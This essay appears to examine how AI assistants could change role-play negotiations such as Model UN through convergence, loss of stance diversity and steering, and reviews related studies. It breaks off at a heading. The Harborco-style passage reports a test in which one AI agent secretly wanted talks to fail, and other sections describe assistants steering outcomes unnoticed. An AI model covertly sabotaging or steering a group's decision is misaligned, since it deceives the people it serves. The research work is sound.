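# Role-play negotiation simulations as a test of how AI assistants affect group decisions

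## Negotiation role-plays and three ways AI could change them

In a role-play negotiation, people argue for assigned parties and try to agree on a text or a deal. The best-known example is Model United Nations (Model UN), where students learn diplomacy by playing the delegates of member states. Role-plays might also show researchers how AI assistants affect a group's decision, because the organisers know what each player has to argue for and can run the same scenario many times. AI assistants here are language models that a player consults, or lets act for them, before or during the talks.

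AI assistants could change a negotiation role-play in three ways. The players' positions might move closer together, distinct positions might disappear from the negotiation, and the outcome might shift in a particular direction. These effects are easy to confuse, and telling them apart takes some knowledge of how committees work.

### From role brief to vote

A committee is a group of players who negotiate with each other towards one outcome. At a school conference, it has perhaps 15 to 50 delegates and lasts a day or a few sessions, according to *Model UN Starter Kit*, a guide for Mongolian schools (Tuvshinjargal, 2025).

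Each delegate works from a role brief, which states whom they represent, what that party wants and what it cannot accept. In a study, the researchers would normally write the brief. At an ordinary conference, the student often receives little more than a country and a topic, and has to work out the rest. Tuvshinjargal recommends a one-page note covering the country's domestic stakes, foreign policy habits, likely allies, red lines and the measures it could realistically support. An AI assistant that helps with this research can therefore change the role before the negotiation starts.

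The next step is the position paper, usually a single page on the problem, the country's view of it and the solutions the country will support. The guide's sample paper gives the Republic of Korea's position on cybersecurity and proposes a UN-led working group, training for developing countries, and partnerships between governments and technology companies.

The chair takes a roll call, and the committee votes on which topic to discuss first. Delegates then give speeches of a minute or two from a speakers' list. After that, the committee moves in and out of caucuses. In a moderated caucus, the chair picks the speakers, who get only thirty or forty-five seconds each on one narrow part of the topic. In an unmoderated caucus, delegates walk around, form blocs and do most of the real bargaining, much of it over wording. If two countries disagree about creating a new international body, somebody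 may suggest a working group under an existing committee, which both can accept without losing face.

The blocs write draft resolutions, which open with background clauses followed by numbered operative clauses that set out what should happen. A draft has sponsors, who wrote it, and signatories, who have only agreed that the committee should debate it. Delegates then propose amendments to particular clauses, debate them, and finally vote on the text.

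A researcher with the position papers, the drafts and the final text can follow a proposal from one delegate's preparation into the outcome, or see where it dropped out. For example, in the guide's sample resolution on cybersecurity, which Korea sponsors with Germany and Canada, three of the five operative clauses closely match the three proposals in Korea's position paper. The other two clauses, on regular reporting and an annual review, are not in the paper.

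Real diplomats would find parts of this odd. Endless writes in *Some Differences Between the United Nations and Model United Nations Conferences* that 95% or more of UN time goes to behind-the-scenes talks, where similar drafts merge before they reach the floor. At Model UN conferences, rival drafts often reach the floor together, and the winner may pass with little more than half the votes. By contrast, roughly 80% of General Assembly resolutions pass by consensus, according to the United Nations' *How Decisions are Made at the UN*. Consensus means only that no member state asked for a vote, and states can join one while still having reservations about the text.

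### Trading and changing one's mind

In a pure negotiation, the parties trade to get what they already know they want, whereas in a deliberation they give each other reasons and may change what they want. Landwehr and Holzinger (2010), in *Institutional determinants of deliberative interaction*, distinguish the two by whether the exchange is public and two-way, so that people can challenge each other's claims, and whether the participants are under pressure to reach a joint decision.

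Deliberation is public, two-way and under pressure to reach a decision, and participants' preferences can converge. Bargaining is also under pressure to decide, but it happens in private, where people have little need to justify their preferences. They will most likely reach a deal without changing those preferences. In a set-piece debate, speakers deliver monologues in turn, with no pressure to decide, and rarely change each other's minds. A discussion among experts is open and two-way, but they don't have to reach a decision. These are ideal types, and Landwehr and Holzinger expect most real talks to fall somewhere in between.

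Model UN includes nearly all of them in an afternoon. The opening speeches are debate, and the huddles in the corner are bargaining. When the committee openly argues over a draft before a vote, it comes fairly close to deliberation. The UN's advice to Model UN players makes these categories even harder to separate. Its *Competitive Bargaining vs. Cooperative problem solving* describes haggling, in which a negotiator always hides the bottom line, and then recommends a different style for international conferences, in which revealing the bottom line may help.

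A player can change position and still follow their role brief. A policy preference, as Landwehr and Holzinger define it, combines a view about what is desirable with a belief about which policy would bring it about. The role brief fixes the goal but usually leaves the belief open. A delegate whose country wants sea walls built quickly may arrive in favour of grants, learn from another delegate that an insurance pool would pay out sooner, and switch while still pursuing the country's goal. A delegate who gives up the sea walls because the other side seemed friendly has stopped playing the role. Both would count as changes of position, so a study also has to check role fidelity, which is how closely a player's arguments match their role brief.

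### Three effects in one invented committee

Convergence means that the private positions of a committee's members move closer together. A private position is the outcome that a player says their party prefers on an issue, reported without the other players seeing it. It has to be private because an agreed text is poor evidence of what the parties want. In Model UN, a majority can outvote everyone else, and even members who join a consensus may still have reservations.

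Stance diversity is the number and spread of distinct positions and proposals that players put forward, within one committee and across parallel committees. Losing it can do harm even when everyone is content with the result. As the United Nations' *The Process of Negotiation* points out, a conference can agree only on something that somebody has proposed.

Steering is a shift of the outcome in a particular direction caused by the AI, whether or not anyone intends it. It resembles what the same guide calls a "constructed fix" in human diplomacy, a compromise that the chair or a few delegates draft for the parties in dispute. According to the guide, smaller countries that propose such solutions can often shape a conference's outcome and advance their own interests. An AI assistant that drafts compromises for half the participants plays a similar role.

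Suppose a committee of four countries has to agree on the yearly size of a flood-defence fund. Their role briefs set their ideal figures at $10, $30, $70 and $90 billion. Each country also prefers a different way of spending the money: grants, loans, an insurance pool or a building programme run by the UN. Without AI, they bargain, keep their preferences and adopt a text that provides $50 billion in grants. The table compares this committee with three that had the same role briefs and an AI assistant.

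| Committee | Private positions after the talks ($ billion) | Spending methods proposed | Adopted text |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 10, 30, 70, 90 | All four | $50 billion in grants |
| Convergence only | 40, 45, 55, 60 | All four | $50 billion in grants |
| Loss of stance diversity only | 10, 30, 70, 90 | Grants | $50 billion in grants |
| Steering only | 20, 40, 80, 100 | All four | $60 billion in grants |

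In the convergence committee, the assistant explained each country's needs to the others, and the average gap between two members fell from about $47 billion to about $12 billion. But the delegates kept arguing in public for their original figures and their own spending methods, and the text was the same as it would have been without the assistant.

In the committee that lost its diversity, all four delegates asked the same assistant to draft a proposal, and it gave each of them a plan for grants. Three of them still privately prefer something else, and nobody brought up the insurance pool.

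A researcher could easily miss the effect on the steering committee, because its assistant persuaded every country to go $10 billion higher and so left the gaps between them unchanged. A study that measured only convergence would find no effect, even though the fund had grown by a fifth. An assistant could also produce the same $60 billion fund without changing any country's private position, by suggesting a clever trade to one wavering delegation.

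In actual committees, these effects will rarely occur separately. An assistant that persuades all four countries to propose and accept $80 billion in grants produces all three at once. Some loss of diversity is also visible only when committees are compared, as when twenty tables each hear the same four different proposals.

### Why simulate at all

Studying real diplomats instead of role-plays would face serious obstacles. Pozniak and Sania (2026) point out in *The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap* that governments have strategic reasons to conceal which AI systems they use and for what, and that the companies selling those systems have commercial reasons to keep quiet. States cannot treat a crisis or a delicate negotiation as a trial run. Even an observer with full access would see only what happened with the AI, not what the same people would have agreed to without it.

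In July 2025, climate negotiators from nine African countries met in Bonn and used AI to set out their priorities and look for common ground. The World Economic Forum's *How AI helps diplomats scale inclusion in global climate negotiations* (2025) describes the meeting and credits the AI with speeding up their alignment. Its authors run the start-up that co-led the project, which is one reason for caution, but even a neutral author could not have tested the claim, because there was no second meeting of the same negotiators without AI to compare it with.

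Ordinary Model UN conferences are easier to get into, but they don't solve this. Some restrict the uses a researcher would want to study. MUNOL (2026), for example, lets delegates use AI to inform themselves but not to write speeches, amendments or resolutions, and SSUNS, another conference, allows background research and brainstorming but not AI-written position papers or clauses. Middlewood's *The Pros and Cons of Using ChatGPT*, a post first drafted by ChatGPT, says that American Model United Nations strongly discourages resolutions written entirely by AI but will not police them. An observer at any of these events would struggle to tell which delegates had used AI, or how. Researchers who want an answer have to run their own committees with the same role briefs and time limits, and give the assistant to only some of them.

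### What kinds of study exist

Searches up to early December 2026 found no published study that randomly assigned AI assistants across Model UN committees and measured convergence, stance diversity and steering together, though unpublished or badly indexed work may exist. There is little research in the wider field as well. Pozniak and Sania screened 79,954 records, mostly by title and abstract, and identified 12 papers on evaluating AI for foreign policy.

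The evidence must therefore come from related studies, most of which used small online groups. Bargaining games are the closest in one respect, since their players have their own interests to defend. *Choose Your Agent* (2026) randomly assigned groups in a three-person game to play unaided or with an AI that served as adviser, coach or stand-in. In *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes* (2026), pairs of people first agreed on a deal, and a language model then suggested a better one. With only two or three players, these games don't involve forming blocs or drafting a resolution.

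Experiments on facilitated discussion use somewhat larger groups and let the AI take part in the conversation. *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026) compared groups that had no facilitator with groups in which a language model messaged either each member privately or everyone at once. *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (Alsobay, 2025) reports on 281 live groups, some with a human facilitator, some with an AI facilitator and some with neither. Members of these groups held different pieces of information and had to pool them to find the best candidate or city, so researchers can score each group's choice against the best answer. A Model UN negotiation among four countries over a flood fund has no such answer, so more agreement among them is not automatically an improvement.

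In other experiments, people speak only for themselves. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Reduce Opinion-Based Network Segregation* (2025) recorded people's stances on controversial topics and gave some of them AI suggestions for their chat messages. *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026) varied the share of AI agents in groups whose members had to agree on descriptions. Neither study gave participants a role brief, so neither can show whether a player drifted from one.

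MIT Sloan (2026) describes a large international AI negotiation competition in which AI agents did the negotiating themselves, leaving no human group to observe. The Harvard Kennedy School hosts an online simulation in which human teams play state and non-state actors with AI support, but the teams compete for an award, according to the announcement in UArctic's *AI Negotiation Challenge* (2026).

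There is little work on Model UN itself. *AI versus Students* (De Maio, Kabalaki and colleagues, 2024) compared position papers by students with papers by ChatGPT, so it covers preparation but not negotiation. Queen's University describes classroom role-plays in which students prepare with whatever AI they like and discuss the experience afterwards. The closest match the searches found is *Application of ChatGPT in the Role-play Game of Modeled United Nations* (Tsai, Shih and Hong, 2023), which made ChatGPT one of the players and looked at how it affected the students' resolutions. Its abstract describes interaction logs and a survey, but no random assignment and no group that played without the AI.

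## Writing a scenario in which a change of position can be seen

The scenario limits what a study can detect, however good its measurements are. If a role brief doesn't say what the party cannot accept, nobody can tell a sensible compromise from a surrender. If all the parties start out wanting much the same thing, an AI assistant can do little to bring them closer.

Researchers can choose between an open Model UN topic, a role-play with points, and an abstract bargaining game. The open topic is the most realistic, and the abstract game is the easiest to score.

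### An open Model UN topic

Players who are given only a country and a topic can propose anything they like. This suits a study of stance diversity, because researchers can compare the proposals made in committees with and without AI.

A concession is wrong if it contradicts the country's policy, and somebody has to judge whether it does. Voting records help a little. In November 2025, 174 states in the General Assembly's Second Committee, which deals with economic matters, voted for a resolution on information technology for sustainable development. Only the United States and Argentina voted against it, according to the United Nations' *List of proposals contained in the report of the Second Committee* (2025). A student who plays the United States and sponsors a similar text seems to contradict US policy. But the student could reply that the new text leaves out whatever the United States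 disliked, and that would be hard to disprove.

Measuring convergence also requires judgement, because somebody has to decide whether the players who changed position were still following their roles. Researchers can detect steering only by running many committees and sorting the adopted texts by direction, and the sorting requires judgement too.

A fuller brief helps even when a game has no points. *Russia–Ukraine Peace & Stability* (Taylor, 2026) describes a prototype game, drafted with GPT's help, in which six players or teams each get a page on their party's interests, vulnerabilities and dilemmas. They record offers and red lines on Post-it notes. A researcher could ask for the red lines before the talks start and check later concessions against them. Taylor also bars any player's argument from settling another government's voluntary decision, so each concession is clearly the conceding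 party's own choice. However, the game awards no victory points, so it gives no way to tell whether a party that gave up one thing for another made a good trade.

### Harborco and other role-plays with points

In a scored role-play, each party has a point value for every option on every issue and a minimum total below which it should refuse the deal. The standard teaching example is Harborco, a negotiation over a new deep-water port.

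A consortium called Harborco has picked the site but needs a federal licence. As MIT OpenCourseWare's *Harborco* explains, the licensing agency will grant one only if at least four of five other parties support the port. Those parties are an environmental coalition, a federation of labour unions, the other ports in the region, the Federal Department of Coastal Resources and the governor of the host state. With Harborco itself, that makes six players, or twelve if they work in pairs. They have to settle five issues:

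- which industries may locate near the port
- how far to limit the environmental damage
- how much preference union members get in hiring
- how much money the federal government contributes
- how much compensation the other ports receive

The game has 55 possible agreements that meet the conditions for approval, but only nine satisfy all six parties (Susskind, 1985, *Scorable Games*). When several groups play at once, some typically reach a deal and some don't, and very few reach a unanimous one. This mix of outcomes is useful for a study because an AI assistant could raise or lower the rate of agreement.

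In *Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness*, Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues (2023) based a test for language models on a version of the same exercise. The test has five issues with three to five options each, which makes 720 possible deals. To score a deal, a party adds up its secret points for the chosen options, to a maximum of 100, and compares the total with its secret minimum.

Scoring outcomes in points lets researchers identify a wrong concession by arithmetic. Abdelnabi and colleagues count "wrong deals", proposals that score less than the proposer's own minimum. The agreement rate can be very misleading without such a count. Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough*, ran a similar game among five AI agents, one of which secretly wanted the talks to fail. When GPT-5.4-Mini played without its reasoning mode, 99.5% of the games ended in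 a deal, but about two thirds of those deals were invalid because a party had accepted less than its minimum.

This makes the game less realistic. Players choose from a menu, so they can't propose an insurance pool, for example, unless the researchers listed one. Their stances can differ only in which listed combinations they propose, and they don't draft any text. Susskind adds that players of scored games want the points that come with an agreement, whereas real negotiators have a strong motive to maximise their own side's benefits. This is a concern for a study of convergence because the game itself already pushes players towards agreement.

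### A small scored scenario

The invented flood-defence fund can become a scored scenario. Four fictional countries have to settle its size, whether it pays out grants or loans, and who runs it. Avara and Belsund flood often and have little money. Corland and Drovia would pay most of the bill, but Drovia prefers a big fund because its engineering firms hope to build the defences.

| | Avara | Belsund | Corland | Drovia |
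|---|---|---|---|---|
| $30 billion | 0 | 0 | 50 | 0 |
| $50 billion | 25 | 15 | 35 | 30 |
| $70 billion | 40 | 30 | 0 | 50 |
| Grants | 40 | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Loans | 10 | 0 | 20 | 30 |
| Run by a UN agency | 20 | 50 | 15 | 10 |
| Run by a donors' board | 0 | 10 | 30 | 20 |
| **Minimum total** | **55** | **55** | **45** | **50** |

Twelve deals are possible. A $50 billion fund that pays grants through a UN agency gives Avara and Belsund 85 points each, Corland 50 and Drovia 60, so it satisfies every brief.

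Suppose the committee raises the figure to $70 billion and changes nothing else. Avara and Belsund then get 100 points each and Drovia gets 80, but Corland gets only 15, which is 30 below its minimum. If Corland's player votes for this deal, anyone with the table can see that the vote is a wrong concession. Yet the four scores add up to 295, up from 280, and no other deal has a higher total, so the deal would count as an improvement in a study that measured outcomes by joint points.

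Corland's player might also follow the brief and vote against the deal, but be outvoted if the rules allow a majority to decide. The researchers therefore need to record how each party voted as well as what the committee adopted.

An assistant can steer a committee even if everyone follows their brief, but this can be seen only if the scenario has more than one acceptable deal. Here, one other deal meets all four minimums. It provides $50 billion in loans through a UN agency and gives Avara 55, Belsund 65, and Corland and Drovia 70 each. If committees without AI split evenly between grants and loans, and committees with AI nearly always choose loans, the assistant has shifted the outcome towards the donors.

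Convergence is hard to measure in a game like this one, because the points fix what each country wants. Corland's best outcome is a $30 billion loan fund run by the donors, both before and after the talks. If Corland's player later reports in private that the country would prefer $70 billion, the player has drifted from the role, so a player who changes their mind for a good reason has no way to show it.

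One way to avoid this is to award points for goals and leave the means open. Avara's brief could give points for each year the sea walls are finished early, and the researchers could include evidence in the scenario about whether grants or loans would build them faster. A player who switched from grants to loans could then still be following the brief. This takes more work, because the researchers have to decide what the evidence supports and make sure the players can work it out.

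### Abstract bargaining games

An abstract game removes most of the story. Players trade items to which researchers have assigned values, as in the three-person chip game in *Choose Your Agent*. A wrong concession is a trade that leaves a player with less value than before. Researchers can also compute the best joint result, so they know how much value each group failed to find and who received the rest.

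This makes abstract games good at showing one kind of steering, where the AI's advice consistently benefits one player at another's expense. They can't show whether an assistant favours larger funds or more power for the UN, because the games contain no policies. They are also poor at showing convergence, since the values are just numbers and players have no beliefs about policy to revise. Stance diversity would mean little more than the variety of offers.

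This leaves out nearly everything that distinguishes a committee, including public reasons, disputed wording and a party to represent. Some exercises fall in between. Susskind's *Corporate Decision Making Role-Play* keeps three organisations as roles but concentrates on whether two or all three form a coalition. That may be a good way to test whether an assistant helps to exclude a party.

### Topics on which everyone already agrees

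In April 2026, the Second Committee at the Model United Nations of the Far West debated "Artificial Intelligence for Sustainable Development". Delegates decided to write one large resolution together, and split into small groups to work on six or seven subtopics. Smith, who covered the session for the conference press while playing a Russia Today correspondent, found that they largely agreed on the goal and were especially keen on AI in healthcare. They disagreed more about military uses, and some proposed a UN body to oversee AI. Smith expected the committee to agree on the resolution, but reported no final vote.

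Suppose a researcher had given AI assistants to half of twenty such committees. Nearly all twenty would probably have ended with a joint resolution with or without AI, so the researcher would find almost no difference and might conclude that AI doesn't draw delegates together. But the test could hardly have shown such an effect, because agreement on this topic was already close to its maximum without AI, a problem known as a ceiling effect.

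The topic would still be of some use, because private positions on military AI might have been far enough apart to move. The other two effects could also show up. For example, every committee might agree, but the ones with AI might all agree on the same UN body with the same powers.

Scored games can also leave little room for improvement. Sarker and colleagues tested whether agents reach more deals when they keep track of whom to trust. With guidance on how to use that information, one model's agreement rate rose by as much as 23 percentage points. Two other models already agreed in more than 94% of games without any help, so they could not have gained that much, and the researchers left them out of the main analysis.

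UN voting records are an easy way to find topics with more conflict. The committee that voted almost unanimously on information technology also passed, in the same month, a resolution against economic coercion of developing countries by 123 to 15, with 39 abstentions, and one on external debt by 126 to 3, with 49 abstentions. Failed amendments may be even more useful, because each one isolates a smaller disagreement. For example, an EU amendment to the resolution on trade lost by 54 votes to 103.

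*Brown International and Public Affairs students 'give peace a chance'* (Watson School of International and Public Affairs, 2026) describes a Brown University exercise on the war in Ukraine. Ten delegations start in open disagreement and have three classes to agree on territory, security guarantees, military limits, reconstruction money and sanctions. Each gets a confidential briefing with its priorities, its red lines and a score out of 100 for leaving without a deal. A country is better off with no deal than with a proposal that scores lower. Any substantive revision resets a proposal's support, so delegations have to decide again whether to accept it. This would give a researcher a new record of which delegations accept the proposal each time the text changes.

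A topic can also be too hard. If no deal meets every party's minimum, players who stay true to their roles won't reach one, and an assistant that helps people find compromises will look useless. Reid Pauly, who teaches the Brown course, says its simulation contains a middle ground acceptable to all the parties.

### A pilot without AI

People in negotiation exercises settle too easily, and a researcher who doesn't know this may blame the AI for it. *Agreement Attraction and Impasse Aversion* (2016) reports that a substantial proportion of people who negotiated face to face accepted a deal worse than their best alternative. Even the word "agreement" seems to matter. In one of the experiments, participants chose a personally worse option about 15% of the time when it was labeled "Option A" and about 30% of the time when it was labeled "Agreement", according to the Association for Psychological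 Science's *Getting to Yes Is Easier Than Saying No*.

The exercises encourage players to reach a deal. *Negotiation Impasses* (Schweinsberg, Thau and Pillutla, 2022) reports that the text of more than 175 negotiation tasks contained 3,055 hits for words that suggest agreement and only 232 for words that suggest a breakdown. Some tasks ask players to record the terms of their deal on a form, which presupposes that they reached one. A professor or experimenter who hopes for a great result is usually in the room too. Outside the classroom, ending without a deal is ordinary. In a survey by Schweinsberg and colleagues, people said that 29% of their most recent negotiations had ended that way.

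It therefore makes sense to run a few committees without AI before the main study, to measure how far apart the private positions are at the start, how many committees reach a deal, and how often someone accepts less than their minimum. If a quarter of Corland's players accept less than their minimum without AI, that rate is the baseline for the committees with AI. An assistant that adds up the points correctly might even lower it.

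If every pilot committee agrees within ten minutes, the researchers can raise the minimums. In the flood-fund table, raising Avara's minimum from 55 to 60 rules out the loan deal and leaves only one deal that all four countries can accept. This makes agreement harder but also removes the choice that would have revealed steering, so the researchers may need to add options elsewhere. They can also state in the instructions that walking away is a legitimate result.

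Another option is to put two people in each role. *The agreement bias in negotiation* found that adding a single teammate made people better at walking away when no worthwhile deal existed. MIT OpenCourseWare also recommends two players per role for Harborco, though for teaching reasons. But pairing doubles the number of participants, and the researchers would have to decide which teammate's private position to count.

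A pilot also catches simple mistakes, such as a brief that leaves players unable to work out their own scores. Those players will make wrong concessions that have nothing to do with AI. In *Negotiation Coaching Bots* (Susskind, Dinnar and colleagues, 2024), which added AI coaches to two role-plays at MIT, staff and volunteers first tried out every role at every stage.

### Real countries or invented ones

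Language models are trained on a good deal of text about real countries. If France will accept a donors' board in a role brief, but the assistant's training data includes years of French statements against one, the assistant may give the player advice that suits the real France and contradicts the brief. Researchers would then record a loss of role fidelity, although the assistant's advice was arguably just well informed. Players also have their own knowledge of the countries, and many will have strong opinions about Ukraine.

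The model's knowledge may also be out of date. According to the United Nations, Denmark's representative, speaking for the EU in another General Assembly committee in 2025, regretted that almost all of the committee's resolutions that used to pass by consensus had gone to a vote that year. An assistant trained on earlier records might wrongly tell a delegate to expect consensus.

If a country is invented, the brief is the only source of the party's position, so departures from it are much easier to spot. The conflict can still be serious. One of the MIT role-plays concerns a hydropower plant in a fictitious South American country, and Columbia SIPA has run two days of simulated peace talks over Jarah, which also appears to be invented. But an invented country has no voting record or old quarrels, and players can't prepare by reading about it, which is a large part of what Model UN delegates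 do. Using one also prevents the test from showing how assistants handle questions about real countries, which real delegates would be asking.

Inventing the names doesn't remove all of a model's assumptions either. An assistant told that Avara is poor and floods often may guess that Avara wants grants, regardless of how its points are assigned. Abdelnabi and colleagues looked for this kind of bias and found that GPT-4 agents argued for or against strong environmental protection in line with their assigned points. That result is reassuring, but it covers only one older model and one issue. A researcher could check a newer assistant by changing Avara's brief so that it prefers loans and seeing whether the advice changes.

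Invented countries are the safer choice for most studies of role fidelity. A study with enough participants could give some committees the flood-fund table with invented names and others the same table with real ones. If the assistant shifts outcomes in a particular direction only when the names are real, its knowledge of those countries is the likely reason.

### More than one scenario

A result from one scenario may be specific to that scenario. Carrasco Pollo, Kapetangeorgis and colleagues (2026), in *[Re] Benchmarking LLM Capabilities in Negotiation through Scoreable Games*, tested several language models on the five games that Abdelnabi and colleagues had published. Mistral-Small ended with an acceptable deal in 80% of its attempts at the base game and in none of its attempts at another. One of the five games keeps the base game's points and rewrites only the story. In that game, Mistral-Small's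 success rate fell from 80% to 60%, while Qwen2.5-72B's rose from 85% to 95%.

Each figure comes from only 20 attempts, so the differences between the two stories could be chance, but a drop from 80% to zero is too large for that. The players were older models facing copies of themselves, and people may be more consistent. Still, nobody would have predicted the other result from the base game alone.

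Sarker and colleagues used 40 different negotiations, which is easy with AI players but far too expensive with committees of people. A study with human participants might include three or four. It would be sensible to vary the story and the points separately, so that the researchers can tell which made the difference.

A language model asked to write the extra scenarios may produce less variety than it seems to. When Carrasco Pollo and colleagues ran the original game-writing prompt ten times with GPT-4, all ten scenarios were about construction projects. After they removed words such as "project" and "resources" from the prompt, the model wrote negotiations over a military budget and the planning of a conference.

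## Choosing what the AI assistant does and who has it

A study that only tells players they may use AI leaves most of its design undecided. MIT Sloan's *4 seats AI can occupy at the negotiating table* describes a framework by Jared Curhan and Jonathan Gratch in which AI can sit in front of a negotiator to bargain for them, beside them to coach them, behind them to support their team, or between the parties to mediate. A result from one arrangement may not hold for the others.

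Researchers have to choose when the AI helps, whether the AI or the player makes the first move, and who has access. Each choice makes some of the three effects more likely than others. Researchers have to predict much of this because existing experiments mostly measured gains, satisfaction or debating points, and few looked at convergence, stance diversity or steering.

### Help before the talks

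Preparation is the easiest stage to control, because each player works alone at a screen. Susskind and colleagues built a separate preparation bot, based on GPT-4 Turbo, for every role in Harborco and in the hydropower role-play. Each bot had the general instructions and only one role's confidential instructions, so it could not reveal another party's secrets. Students could choose a bot that encouraged questions, one that offered advice or one that challenged their plans.

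This kind of bot should help role fidelity, since it keeps bringing players back to their briefs. The bigger risk is to stance diversity, because several players may get the same idea from the same model. Convergence is less likely at this stage because the players haven't yet heard from each other.

A negotiator's back table is the organisation they answer to. The MIT team added "back-table" bots that let each player have a short, timed conversation with a simulated member of another party's organisation, to learn what that party wanted. Corland's player could arrive at the talks already knowing why Avara needs grants, and might have changed position before meeting anyone. Researchers who first asked for private positions when the talks opened would miss that change, so they should ask after the player has read the brief and before the player opens the assistant. They also have to decide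 how much the bot may reveal, because one that has Avara's points table could give away the minimum Avara would accept.

The students liked the bots. After Harborco, 82% said they felt better prepared and 77% said they had become better at discovering other parties' interests. But these are self-ratings from five groups, with no comparison group. Some students also had trouble using the coaching to reach better deals for everyone.

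Stronger evidence on preparation comes from debating. *When GenAI increases inequality* (Roldán-Monés, 2024) reports a randomised trial with 142 undergraduates at two Spanish universities in the spring of 2023. Everyone debated once without AI. Half then had 20 minutes of training in ChatGPT (GPT-3.5 at the time) and could use it to prepare for the remaining rounds. The other half had a 20-minute break and could prepare with the ordinary internet. Judges who knew nothing about the experiment scored recordings of the debates.

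Students with ChatGPT scored 2.2% higher on average, a difference small enough to be chance in a trial of this size. The benefit seems to have gone to the stronger students. Scholarship holders scored 11.8% higher with ChatGPT than without it, compared with 1.5% for everyone else. Only about 21 of the 142 students held scholarships, so the exact figure is unreliable, but a second measure of ability shows a similar pattern. ChatGPT added about 2.4 points out of 50 for students who had scored in the top half in the first round, and nothing for those in the bottom half.

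If that carries over to committees, giving everyone the same assistant could widen the gap between strong and weak players. A strong player who happened to represent Drovia might pull the fund towards Drovia's preferences, and in a single committee this would look like steering. Assigning roles at random across many committees should even this out.

Another of Roldán-Monés's results would not even out, because it depended on which side a student had to defend. Each debate topic had one side with strong support in economic research and one with little or none. ChatGPT raised scores by 1.7 points for students defending the well-supported side and did nothing for the others. An assistant might therefore tilt a committee without being instructed to, because good arguments are easier to find for the policies in some role briefs. The trial used GPT-3.5, which is now very old, and newer models may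 be better at defending a weak case. The debates also ended with a winner and no agreed text, so the trial doesn't show whether preparing with AI makes agreement more likely.

### Advising, commenting or acting

During the talks, the AI can propose a move, comment on the player's move or make the move for the player. *Choose Your Agent* compared all three in a game from *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2025).

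Three players start with ten chips of each colour. A green chip is worth 50 cents to everyone. For the other colours, each player has private values between 10 cents and a dollar, so someone who values blue chips at 20 cents can profitably sell them to someone who values them at 90. On each of nine turns, one player offers chips of one colour for chips of another, and the other two privately accept or decline. If both accept, the computer picks one of them at random. Players earn a bonus based on how much the total value of their chips increases.

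The experiment had 243 participants in 81 groups. Each group played three games in random order, with a different kind of help from Gemini 2.5 Flash in each:

- The Advisor recommended a move, which the player could accept, change or ignore.
- The Coach commented on a move that the player had already drafted.
- The Delegate made the move itself, and the player could not stop it.

All three players had access to the same kind of help, and each decided on every turn whether to use it. Players could not see whether the others had used it.

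| | Advisor | Coach | Delegate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Players who would choose it for another game | 44% | 15% | 19% |
| Offers made with AI | 55% | 43% | 49% |
| Change in the group's joint gains, as a share of the maximum | +0.006 | +0.026 | +0.084 |
| Average joint gain per accepted trade, offer made with AI | $3.20 | $2.90 | $3.29 |
| Average joint gain per accepted trade, offer made without AI | $2.68 | $2.75 | $3.11 |

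The remaining 21% of players would have chosen no AI. Players clearly preferred the Advisor, and several said they liked staying in control. But only the Delegate noticeably raised joint gains, from about 54% of the possible maximum to about 62%.

That rise is not statistically significant at the usual 0.05 threshold after correcting for the number of comparisons. Its uncorrected p-value is 0.033, meaning that a difference at least this large would occur about 3% of the time if the Delegate had no effect. But the researchers compared three kinds of help with the baseline, and with three independent tests and no real effects, at least one p-value would fall below 0.05 about 14% of the time. They therefore used a correction that multiplies the smallest of the three p-values by three, which raises this one to 0.100.

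The baseline is also a problem, because none of the 81 groups played without access to AI. The no-AI figure comes from 72 groups in the earlier experiment by Qian and colleagues, so groups were not randomly assigned to play with or without AI. *Choose Your Agent* describes the pay in the two experiments as identical, with a base of $10, but Qian and colleagues report a base of $4. Their groups also played two games each, while the later groups played three. Joint gains in the later experiment rose from 0.556 in the first game to 0.611 in the third. This rise is more than half the size of the Delegate effect and could reflect chance or practice. The comparison between the Delegate and the Advisor is more trustworthy, because the same groups played with both in random order.

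### The human filter

*Choose Your Agent* attributes the Delegate's advantage to a "human filter", meaning that players altered or ignored much of what the AI recommended. Players changed 29% of the offers they requested from the Advisor, more often making the trade smaller than larger. The Coach had even less influence. Only 31% of players changed their offer after hearing its comments, and players kept their original decision to accept or decline 96% of the time, even when the AI recommended the opposite.

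Players filtered the advice, but this doesn't fully explain the results. They used the Delegate for a smaller share of their offers than they used the Advisor for. The two kinds of help led to almost the same number of accepted trades, 160 and 158, and those trades were almost equally good. The larger difference was in the offers that players made without AI, which did much better in Delegate games. Perhaps the Delegate's offers improved the bargaining for everyone. Or, as the researchers acknowledge, the better bargainers may have chosen to play by hand when the alternative was to hand over control completely.

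Time pressure may have mattered too. The model took more than ten seconds of each 60-second turn to respond, so players had to read and edit its advice in a hurry. Coaching may work better with more time. Harvard's Program on Negotiation describes an experiment with a system called ACE, which identified people's mistakes in one negotiation and gave them feedback before a second. They improved more than people who received no feedback or a different kind. Model UN has natural breaks for such feedback, such as the time between sessions.

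In a committee, it may be good that players reject some of the assistant's advice. A player in the chip game who rejects a profitable trade loses money, but a Corland player who rejects a plan for a $70 billion fund is following the brief. A study should therefore count rejections of advice that fits a player's brief separately from rejections of advice that contradicts it.

An Advisor seems the most likely of the three to reduce stance diversity, because the AI's idea comes first and players sent it on unchanged 71% of the time. With a Coach, the player comes up with the first idea, so stance diversity should fall less. With a Delegate, the main concerns are steering and role fidelity, because the model's tendencies enter the negotiation directly. Players' private positions are less likely to converge with a Delegate, since a player who hasn't followed the argument has little reason to change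 their mind.

Models may tend to concede in bargaining. Qian and colleagues had groups of language models play the chip game among themselves. In the three-colour version, the models earned 62% of the maximum, about as much as people did (59%), but they made cautious offers that gave the other side a good deal and that other models usually accepted. People made offers that looked fairer but were rejected more often. A study that measured only joint gains would have missed this difference. The models were GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, so researchers should check whether a current model does the same before letting it act for a party with red lines.

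Delegation does not necessarily make outcomes more alike, though. Qian and colleagues cite an experiment by Imas, Lee and Misra in which people wrote instructions for AI agents that then bargained for them. Outcomes varied more than when people bargained directly, apparently because their instructions differed so much. If the researchers gave every Delegate in a committee the same instructions, that source of variety would be lost.

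### Having access is not the same as using it

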